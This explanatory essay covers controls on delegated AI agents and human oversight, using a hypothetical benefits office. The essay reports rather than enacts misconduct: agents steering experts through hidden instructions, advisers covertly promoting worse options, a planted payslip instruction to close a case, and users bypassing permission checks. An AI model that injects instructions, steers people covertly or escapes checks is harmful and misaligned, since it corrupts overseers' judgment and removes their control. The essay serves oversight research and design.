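Agents often split a job and hand parts of it to other agents. The benefits office's mandate forbids such sub-delegation, but suppose the director changes that. The main rule is that no agent may pass on authority it does not have. If *P*(*x*) is the set of actions that *x* may take, then whenever agent *a* delegates to agent *b*,

*P*(*b*) ⊆ *P*(*a*).

The sign ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proves by induction that authority can never grow along a chain of any length. The rule guarantees this for the first handover, and each later one can only keep or remove permissions. Here is a chain with three links:

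| Link | Permitted actions | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Director to overpayment agent | Read wage records, read benefit records, ask for documents, close a case, draft a demand | All flagged cases, until the mandate expires |
| Overpayment agent to records agent | Read wage records, read benefit records | Today's 50 cases, until midnight |
| Records agent to payslip reader | Read wage records | One case, for ten minutes |

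The set of permitted actions shrinks from five to two and then to one. If a forged payslip contains a hidden instruction to close the case, the payslip reader cannot follow it, because the records agent had no power to close cases and so could not pass it on. If the payslip reader needs bank statements, no agent in the chain can grant access to them, and *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) requires a new grant from an independent authority.

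Limits on quantity also need to apply to an agent's helpers combined. If the overpayment agent may draft 50 demands a day and starts ten helpers, each with permission to draft 50, together they could draft 500 even though each stays within its delegator's limit. The Agent Operating System paper therefore requires that the budgets of all helpers working at the same time total no more than the delegating agent's remaining budget.

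*DelegateGuard* (2026) applies the subset rule to purposes, types of data and destinations as well as to operations. In its example, an agent that summarises confidential contracts hands the formatting to a helper, which may send its result only to the user. If the agent tries to add an outside web address as a destination, the system rejects the handover before the helper starts work. Each grant also states how many further handovers it allows, and that number falls with each handover. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), by Ibrahim and Li of Huawei, includes a similar limit among its types of delegation, along with delegation that holds only under stated conditions or needs the consent of several people.

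To apply the rule, software has to determine which of two permissions is narrower. This is easy when one covers a single case and the other covers all cases. It is harder to determine whether "help the claimant" is narrower than "resolve the complaint", and Ibrahim and Li leave such comparisons to people who know the field. The subset rule also doesn't correct a first grant that was too broad. The key in PocketOS's file allowed everything, so an agent could have given any number of helpers the power to delete the database without breaking the rule.

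### Singapore's framework

Singapore has published some of the most detailed official advice on these limits. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and revised it in May. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

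The framework asks organisations to limit three things: the tools and systems an agent can reach, its freedom to plan its own work, and the damage it can do if it malfunctions. It prefers limits that software enforces to limits written in a prompt. If an agent should not use a tool, the organisation should block the tool instead of telling the agent to leave it alone. The framework also recommends that

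- an agent's authority should last only for a set time or session, and the agent should generally not be able to transfer it,
- people should not give an agent permissions that they do not have themselves,
- a person should approve high-stakes, irreversible or out-of-the-ordinary actions,
- the system should refuse an action by default if the human supervisor is unreachable or nobody has set a policy for it.

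Refusing by default deals with actions that nobody foresaw, but not with unforeseen facts, such as a wage record that belongs to someone else.

The framework's case studies show companies applying such limits. Dayos, an automation company, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles 60% of requests alone, including password resets and requests for access. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve, and it does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Dayos considers the first group fully reversible, which seems optimistic, because someone wrongly given access to a file may read it before the company withdraws the access.

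Terminal 3, a data privacy company, caps the total bank transfer its payroll agent can make. Before each monthly run, the director of human resources sets the cap at base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks anything outside the authorised limits. The cap will stop a payroll with an extra zero, but not one that pays the right total to the wrong employees. The case studies describe how the companies designed their controls but don't report how often those controls failed.

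### Limits that change with the evidence

Officials can read a fixed limit, and a court can check whether the office kept to it. But a limit that suits a new agent will be too tight if the agent proves reliable, and may be too loose if its work gets worse. Dayos plans to reconsider its strictest category as safeguards improve. Some researchers favor limits that adjust continuously.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that whoever delegates a task should keep reassessing the delegation during the work. A changed instruction, a security alert, an overspent budget or a failed check would prompt the delegator to find the cause and, if necessary, reassign the task partway through. Irreversible tasks would get stricter safeguards than reversible ones. The delegator would also split a task until someone can verify the result of each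 part. That suits an overpayment calculation, which an official can redo, but not a decision on a hardship waiver, which has no correct answer to check against. The paper proposes this framework but does not report a test of it.

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, gives a mathematical version. An organisation has a recommendation from an AI system, *u*(AI), and another from a method it has already validated, *u*(ref). It acts on a weighted average:

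*u* = α × *u*(AI) + (1 − α) × *u*(ref).

The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much authority the AI has. If the AI recommends putting 80% of a fund into shares, the reference method recommends 50%, and α is 0.25, the fund puts 57.5% into shares. After each round, the policy updates its estimate of the conditions it is operating in using Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. It then chooses α based on that estimate, the AI's record and the risk. The policy also receives the AI's stated confidence, but the design does not treat confidence as trust, so a model should not gain authority merely by reporting higher confidence.

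Dixon compared this policy with five simpler ones that used the same information: a fixed weight, a threshold on confidence, a weight based only on past reliability, a rule that pulls the AI's recommendation towards the reference (Bayesian shrinkage), and a policy modelled on American guidance for banks' use of models. Dixon's policy scored highest when the AI was fragile, improving or good, but shrinkage did best when the AI was persistently poor.

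These results come from simulated data and a replay of past markets, so they are a weak basis for using the policy elsewhere. Dixon measured success by "governance utility", which the policy is designed to maximise, and this gave it an advantage over simpler rules. Market forecasts can also be checked quickly, whereas a benefits office may not learn that a demand was wrong until the claimant appeals. Many people never appeal, so an automatic policy could count their silence as success and give the agent more authority. Many decisions also cannot be averaged, because they are yes-or-no choices such as whether to refer someone for prosecution.

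Fixed and adaptive limits can work together. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) distinguishes the outer bound of an agent's authority from the part the agent may use at a given moment. A person can set the outer bound and let software reduce the usable part as soon as something looks wrong. *Artificial Id* (2026) argues that an agent's own adaptation must never enlarge its authority. A public office also has a legal reason to have a person approve every increase, because letting the agent do more is a new act of delegation.

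The benefits office could set a maximum of 400 demands a day and start the agent at 50. Officials would recalculate a random sample of its demands from the original records. If 300 in a row were correct, the office could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%, and the director could sign an increase to 100. A serious error would automatically return the limit to 50. But an agent that gets 4% of its demands wrong has almost no chance of producing 300 correct ones in a row, so it would stay at 50 a day, and seven-eighths of the cases would be left to officials or remain in the queue. If the director finds that backlog unacceptable, she can allow more errors, but she must state in writing how many wrong demands she is prepared to send.

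## Giving reviewers the time, knowledge and power to control

Limits cap the damage an agent can do, but the benefits office's ten reviewers still have to find the mistakes in individual cases. Even if they work hard, they could sign all 100,000 demands and still be unable to stop the wrong ones.

### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that reliably. They arrive at four conditions:

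- causal power: some action open to her would change the outcome,
- epistemic access: she knows enough to see the risk and to know which action would avert it,
- self-control: she can choose that action and carry it out,
- fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk.

They hold that a reviewer is effective if and only if she meets all four conditions, so strength in one cannot make up for the lack of another. A person has no causal power if her stop button is broken, or if her organisation ignores her objections by default. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles may have a working button and good screens, but if nothing happens for weeks, her mind will normally wander, and she loses self-control in this sense.

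Reviewers may lack the right intentions even when they bear no malice. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must both check hiring software for unfairness and invite only the best candidates. If the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable on paper, her two duties conflict. Requiring reviewers to justify their decisions may make them more careful, but a reviewer who has to file a report after every override may let a doubtful result stand. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers may not be able to keep out people with bad intentions, but a motivating job makes good intentions more likely.

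On this account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible. A reviewer who never had access to the payslips therefore can't fairly be blamed for missing what was in them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight gives people the responsibility to prevent harm without the agency to do so.

The definition helps in finding out why a review fails, but not in deciding whether a particular review is good enough. Sterz and colleagues leave open how much knowledge and power is "sufficient", because that varies with the setting. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. An office needs both approaches, because the director could not tell from poor results alone whether to buy better screens or hire more people.

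| Condition | How it can be missing while a reviewer signs every demand | Closest duty in the EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She rejects a demand, and the agent proposes it again the next morning until someone accepts it | People must be able to override or stop the system, and reviewers must have authority |
| Epistemic access | Her screen shows the agent's summary but not the payslips | People must be able to understand the system's limits and interpret its output |
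| Self-control | It is her 38th case of the day and she has stopped reading the second page | People must be able to stay aware of automation bias |
| Fitting intentions | Her bonus depends on how many cases she closes | Hardly any |

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act divides these duties between the company that supplies a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The Commission's *Article 26* requires the user to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

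Neither article sets a minimum time per case, and Article 26 leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources. An office could name ten trained officials with full authority, allow them nine minutes for each case and claim that it complies. A claimant's lawyer could answer that oversight has to be effective and that necessary support includes time. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody says how to meet the duty or who the person is. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that teams point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart may establish authority, but it is not evidence of the other three conditions.

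Sterz and colleagues also point out that Article 14 lists what reviewers must understand about a system's output but does not mention its input. This gap could harm the woman with the €1,200 letter. If her file contains another person's wages, the agent's calculation may still be clear, correct and easy to interpret, and a reviewer who checks only the calculation will approve it.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches passers-by against a list of faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. A countersignature from a colleague who has not checked the match is not enough. But the rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception removes much of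 the protection, because a false match in those settings can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include reclaiming public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives a deadline of August 2030 for systems used by public authorities that are already on the market when the duties begin. The benefits office could therefore run an older agent for years before Article 26 binds it, although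 the data protection rules on automated decisions apply now.

### Nine minutes or thirty

The ten reviewers have 15,000 hours a year for 100,000 cases, or nine minutes per case, ignoring the time spent on referrals for prosecution. If a proper review takes 30 minutes, because the reviewer has to open the wage records, redo the calculation and read what the claimant wrote, the office can properly review 30,000 cases a year.

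If it picks them at random, they will contain about 30% of the 4,000 wrong debts, or 1,200. It can do better by ranking cases by signs of error, such as a missing payslip or two people with the same name. Suppose the 30,000 highest-ranked cases contain 60% of the wrong debts. Then 2,400 wrong debts reach a reviewer and 1,600 do not. Reviewers also come across errors more often, since 8% of the debts they see are wrong instead of 4%.

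Reviewers will not catch every error that reaches them. The table assumes that they catch 80% of wrong debts when they have 30 minutes and 20% when they have nine, and that the office sends every demand that nobody stops. Both rates are invented, and an office has to test its own reviewers to find the real ones.

| Arrangement | Minutes per reviewed case | Wrong debts that reach a reviewer | Wrong debts caught | Wrong debts sent |
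|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten reviewers, all cases | 9 | 4,000 | 800 | 3,200 |
| Ten reviewers, 30,000 random cases | 30 | 1,200 | 960 | 3,040 |
| Ten reviewers, 30,000 highest-ranked cases | 30 | 2,400 | 1,920 | 2,080 |
| 34 reviewers, all cases | 30 | 4,000 | 3,200 | 800 |

More generally, let *r* be the share of errors that the ranking puts in front of reviewers, *d* the share of those that a proper review catches, and *q* the share that a quick look at every case would catch. Reviewing fewer cases well prevents more errors whenever

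*r* × *d* > *q*.

With these figures the left side is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so a quick look at everything would be better only if it caught more than 48% of all errors. It might do so if most errors were obvious, such as a debt of €120,000 for a part-time cleaner, but a cap on the value of each demand would already stop those. The errors that need a person are usually hidden in the documents, and nine minutes is a short time to find them.

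Under selective review, nobody looks at the errors the ranking fails to predict. If the software has never learned to recognise a kind of mistake, the people who suffer from it will always be among the 70,000. The office can check for this by giving reviewers 1,000 random low-ranked cases a year, which would take 500 hours. If the ranking works as assumed, about 23 of those debts will be wrong. A much higher number would mean that the ranking works worse than the office believed. Someone also has to look for patterns across cases, which Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, because a reviewer who corrects one miscounted bonus cannot know that the agent has miscounted 500 others.

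The office cannot send the 70,000 demands that nobody has reviewed, because the invented statute requires an official to decide on each one. It could ask the legislature for the power to automate these decisions, leave up to €84 million uncollected, or hire more reviewers. Reviewing every case for 30 minutes would take 50,000 hours, which requires 34 reviewers. If each costs €60,000 a year, another invented figure, the 24 additional reviewers would cost €1.44 million, or 1.2% of the €120 million in proposed debts. The office could pay them even if it recovered only a tenth of those debts. Reviewers therefore have only nine minutes per case because of how the director spends her budget, which she can change.

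Approving every demand quickly lets the office state that an official approved each one, but this helps the office in court more than it helps claimants. A claimant who receives a letter with an official's name on it will assume that the official looked at her file, and may pay a debt she does not owe. If the legislature allowed automated demands, the letter could tell her that nobody had reviewed her case and explain how to ask for a review.

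The time per case can also shrink without anyone deciding to shorten it. If the office connects a new data source and the number of flagged cases doubles, reviewers' time per case halves to four and a half minutes. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures of systems with several agents. An office can guard against this by tying the agent's daily limit to the number of reviewers at work, so that the agent slows down when two of them are ill.

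### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, or two and a half weeks' work for one doctor. The doctors used a process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which according to ProPublica let them reject a claim on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) recounts the investigation and the lawsuit that followed.

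Cigna called the report misleading. It said the review happens only after treatment, so nobody is denied care, and that most patients pay nothing extra even if the claim is denied. It described PxDx as a simple, industry-standard way to speed up payment for common and relatively cheap tests, and said it was "not powered by AI or an algorithm".

If that is right, the harm was smaller than the number of denials suggests. A doctor may even have little to add when a fixed list settles which tests an insurer pays for with each diagnosis. Still, the reply does not explain what the doctors contributed in 1.2 seconds, and the health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary. The doctors presumably had the training and authority to make that decision, but if ProPublica's account is accurate, they lacked the facts about the patient.

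Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In spring 2025 the federal judge Dale Drozd granted part of Cigna's motion to dismiss and denied the rest, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). He found that the plaintiffs had not alleged enough facts to claim the denied benefits, but let them amend that claim. A Cigna medical officer also testified that PxDx had not been used on the claims of three plaintiffs, who had no evidence to the contrary.

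Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in plan members' interests, could continue. Cigna had argued that its doctors' control over PxDx met the plans' requirements. Judge Drozd rejected a reading that would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He was interpreting these plans' wording, so his ruling does not set a general standard for human review. No court has decided whether the allegations are true. Two named plaintiffs remained after a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August, and in another *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 24 August the parties agreed to ask for more time.

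### Approval fatigue

Even a reviewer who has 30 minutes may stop using that time. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention in people who have to approve many actions in a row. Mitchell and colleagues explain how AI agents cause it. Users must supervise the agent while finishing their own job. The agent keeps asking for permission, and its plans, commands and intermediate results appear faster than anyone can read them. People make routine decisions quickly and by habit, and they do not easily switch to slow, careful reasoning in the middle of a task. They also take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do exactly what its plan describes.

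The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in industrial control rooms in 1983 and called it an irony of automation. The more a machine does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when needed. This can erode the operator's skills over years, but a reviewer can lose track of what an agent is doing within an afternoon.

Mitchell and colleagues add that the effects of fatigue could compound. Companies often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and may train later versions on it. If tired people approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training will favour agents that produce them, and those summaries will make the next reviewer less careful. This is plausible, but their position paper reports no test of it.

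Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks users before it runs many commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole pieces of work, so they are willing to refuse.

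Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people may be more careful in real work. Testers who reached 50 requests may also have clicked faster from the start, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. Still, Mitchell and colleagues would predict this decline.

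Many users turn off permission requests. In 25% of interactive sessions, users start Claude Code in a mode that bypasses the permission checks. A company that requires approval for every small step may therefore end up with no approvals.

### How far the remedies have been tested

*Fewer requests* has the most direct evidence. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a separate AI classifier lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic found that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode included a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. Anthropic sells the product, and it did not assign users to the two modes at random, so part of the difference may come from the kind of work they did.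 The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

A benefits office cannot copy this fully, because a classifier's approval is not an official's decision. But under the office's mandate, reviewers already don't have to review the payslip letters, and the office can also ask them for one judgment on a whole case instead of a click for each step. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage more when they judge something as a whole, though a plan also contains more to disagree with.

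*Deliberate pauses* make the reviewer think before she sees or accepts the agent's answer. For example, she might have to enter her own total before the screen shows the agent's €1,200. Sterz and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which making people think for themselves somewhat reduced their reliance on wrong AI advice but also made them like the system less. Reviewers will probably complain, and some will learn to type in any number to get past the screen. A pause also doesn't help a reviewer who cannot open the file.

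*Rotation* moves people between tasks, or has them do the same task sometimes with AI and sometimes without. In a 1996 flight-simulator experiment, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people monitor an automated engine display, and those who took over the task by hand for ten minutes caught more failures afterwards. This supports having reviewers work out some debts without AI. But watching a gauge for an hour or two is very different from reading files for months, and the experiment doesn't show how often an office should rotate its staff. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks and shifts, but did not test them on people who oversee agents.

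*A second reviewer* helps only if the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each independently catches 80% of wrong debts, together they catch 96%. If both read the same summary, or the second can see that the first has approved, they tend to miss the same errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a second check for consequential actions but do not report testing one.

If two people each spent 30 minutes on every debt they reviewed, the benefits office could cover 15,000 cases instead of 30,000. If those 15,000 contained 40% of the wrong debts, the pairs would catch about 1,540, compared with 1,920 for single reviewers covering all 30,000. One careful reviewer is therefore the better use of time for debts. Referrals for prosecution are different, because there are few of them and a mistake can give someone a criminal record. Having a second official review all 1,000 referrals would bring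 the time spent on them to 6,000 hours and leave enough for 18,000 proper reviews of debts.

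## Testing whether the reviewers really decide

The benefits office planned its reviews assuming that a reviewer with 30 minutes catches 80% of the wrong debts she sees. That guess could be badly wrong, because a reviewer can have the time, the documents and the power to refuse, and still adopt the agent's view instead of forming her own. Several experiments have measured how often people do this, and an office can use similar methods to test its own staff.

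### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

In October 2026 Herdagdelen and colleagues published the randomised trial that Foss took as his starting point. It involved 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what effect a measure has had. Each specialist played the lead analyst at a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. The board wanted to know whether to offer the service to every farm or end it, and considered a productivity gain of about 3–4% enough to justify the service. The analysts examined the data with Claude Code, then submitted an estimate and a recommendation.

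Before recommending anything, they had to make four choices, each with two defensible options. For instance, they could measure productivity by harvest per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and they could count every farm equally or give large producers more weight. For each choice, and for the recommendation itself, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for it honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted that option.

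In the four analytical choices, the analysts took the agent's side 86% of the time. An analyst who ignored the agent would still agree with it half the time by chance, so the agent determined somewhat fewer choices than that figure suggests. The researchers' main estimate, which allows for this, is that an analyst was 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option if the agent favoured it than if the agent favoured the alternative (roughly 86% against 14%).

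The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and statistically uncertain: chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5%. But this estimate covers only what the agent said about the recommendation, not the four earlier choices, which largely determined the numerical results. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations just from the sides the agent had taken on those four choices, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation.

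According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of decisions. In 39% of them, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Analysts who already had a view switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them.

Afterwards, more than half the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. None suspected that someone had assigned the agent its preferences.

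The trial has limits. The researchers instructed the agent to argue for one side, which an ordinary agent may not do so consistently. Without such instructions, however, it still picked the same five options in 91% of runs, so it favours certain options even when not told to. The trial used a single invented case, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. Almost a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers also registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which makes it less certain that they fixed their methods before seeing any results. These limits can't easily account for an effect of 72 points, but the effect may well be smaller among people who know their field and have to live with the outcome.

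Taking the agent away would not have produced better work either. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, and the median analyst needed 90 minutes. With the agent, 6% had such flaws and the median time was 65 minutes. The analysts got much better calculations but gave up most of the judgment. A colleague checking their reports for mistakes would have missed that loss of judgment, because neither option was a mistake.

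### Why asking reviewers is not enough

Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes from the trial that people's own accounts do not fully reveal how much an AI influenced them, so an office cannot rely only on asking its reviewers whether they formed their own view. The same problem can arise without AI. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, recalls an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students listings with manipulated asking prices. The prices swayed both groups about equally. The students admitted it, but most of the estate agents said they had relied on the property and their professional judgment.

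People may also fail to notice when the advice is bad. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday choices such as buying a fitness tracker. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option. These advisers shifted preferences towards that option by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions, and between 76% and 87% of the people they misled still called them helpful. The participants were consumers with little at stake, not officials, but the finding is a good reason not to rely on a satisfaction survey, or on a box on the approval form that reads "I have reached my own conclusion".

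### Green's review of 41 policies

Governments have relied on human reviewers for years without testing them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stressed that officials may depart from the algorithm's recommendations. Seven required "meaningful" human involvement, which generally meant that the reviewer can disagree with the algorithm, understands it and considers all the relevant information.

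Green concluded that the great majority of the research gave no reason to expect human oversight to work. Even a nominal reviewer can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions. Reviewers' discretion often made decisions worse. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London, by contrast, trusted their live facial recognition system too much, judging its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

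Green would require an agency to show that its form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm, and to publish that evidence for democratic review. This seems right, though his reading of the research may be too pessimistic about experienced staff. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found people deferring to faulty AI advice and four that did not. In five of the nine, the participants were online workers paid by the task, who had no stake in questions such as whether a stranger would reoffend. Studies of experts doing tasks from their own jobs found much weaker evidence of deference, or none.

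Green himself mentions one encouraging case. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare workers use an algorithm that scores how much risk a child may face. De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that a technical fault had produced wrong scores for some families, and that the workers, who also used other information about the families, were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones.

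### Automation bias

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's suggestion against the evidence, leads to two kinds of mistake. A reviewer makes an error of commission if she approves the €1,200 debt even though the payslip in the file shows another person's date of birth. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks a missing payslip because the agent did not flag it. The October trial measured neither because the agent never recommended a wrong option.

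*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured errors of commission among 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
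|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A great deal | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers lost almost half their accuracy. The task came from their own profession, so the bias is not limited to online workers.

People are less likely to check when checking is tedious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and people who viewed AI more favourably also corrected fewer. In the benefits office, some reviewers will agree just because agreeing takes one click, while finding out whether two people share a name means opening another database.

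Many of the guidelines Green examined recommend explaining the AI's reasoning to the reviewer. Yet in studies he cites, explanations made people trust recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong. In one study, this happened even though the explanations were unrelated to how the algorithm worked. For example, a reviewer may read "wages of €1,900 in March exceed the limit, so €1,200 is repayable", see that the sentence makes sense and the subtraction is correct, and feel she has checked the case. But the wages belong to someone else, and the explanation has drawn her attention away from whose they are. Language models may make this problem worse because they can produce a fluent explanation for almost any conclusion, though *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the studies it reviewed had not tested this directly.

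Explanations do not always have this effect. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment on parole decisions in which explanations about fairness led to fairer decisions. The effect probably depends a good deal on what the explanation contains. An explanation that shows the payslip next to the claimant's date of birth makes a wrong match easy to see, whereas one that only justifies the debt gives the reviewer a reason to stop checking.

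### Recruiters, doctors and cadets

Reviewers can also reject much of the advice they receive without correcting what is wrong with it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. Some worked alone, while others received advice from an AI that either ignored gender and nationality or favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those who received advice which kind of AI they had.

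The participants followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Those without AI somewhat favoured women, while those with the discriminatory AI favoured men. But even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and their own preferences about gender and nationality influenced them as much as they influenced people working without AI. In interviews, participants asked for guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned whether a decision had turned out well.

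Oversight works better in some settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with the general public on an identification task. When an AI gave wrong advice on easy cases, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. In a randomised trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* checked whether doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments, and could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the assessments from those of doctors who had not. This suggests that the doctors did not copy the assessments, but it does not show that they would have caught a wrong one.

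In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals use an AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to hand in invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined what the agent produced, and so finished less. An office that rewards reviewers for the number of cases they close will discourage them from working this way.

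These results differ too much for an office to assume that any one of them applies to its own staff. A team of officials with good files may resemble the Allegheny workers or the radiologists, and the office has to find out which.

### A test with planted errors

While the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, an article in The Parliament Magazine called for the law to require tests of human oversight. The articles on oversight in the final Act do not tell an office to test its reviewers, but it can do so anyway. In ordinary cases nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the office needs some cases in which it does. The invented benefits office could proceed like this:

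1. Senior officials take 200 closed cases in which they have established the correct debt, change the personal details, and plant one error in each. They might insert another person's payslip or count a yearly bonus as monthly pay. They also prepare 200 cases in which the agent's demand is correct.
2. Over six months, the software mixes these 400 cases into the normal queue. Reviewers know that some cases are tests but not which ones, and the system holds back every letter that a test case would produce.
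3. In a random half of the cases, the reviewer records her own figure before the screen shows the agent's. In the rest she sees the agent's figure from the start, as usual.
4. The office compares each final decision with the known answer.

Suppose the reviewers catch 120 of the 200 planted errors, or 60%. A different set of 200 would have given a somewhat different result. With *p* for the share caught and *n* for the number of errors, the usual formula for a 95% interval gives

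*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40/200) ≈ 0.60 ± 0.07.

The true rate for errors of this kind is therefore probably between 53% and 67%, well below the 80% the office assumed. A reviewer who sees the 30,000 highest-ranked cases sees 2,400 of the 4,000 wrong debts each year.

| Share of errors caught | Wrong debts corrected | Wrong debts left standing, of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
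| 80% (the assumption) | 1,920 | 2,080 |
| 67% (upper end) | 1,608 | 2,392 |
| 60% (the test result) | 1,440 | 2,560 |
| 53% (lower end) | 1,272 | 2,728 |

Reviewers approved 960 of the 2,560 left standing and never saw the other 1,600. More training might reduce the number approved but cannot affect the number never seen, which depends on the ranking and on how many reviewers the office employs.

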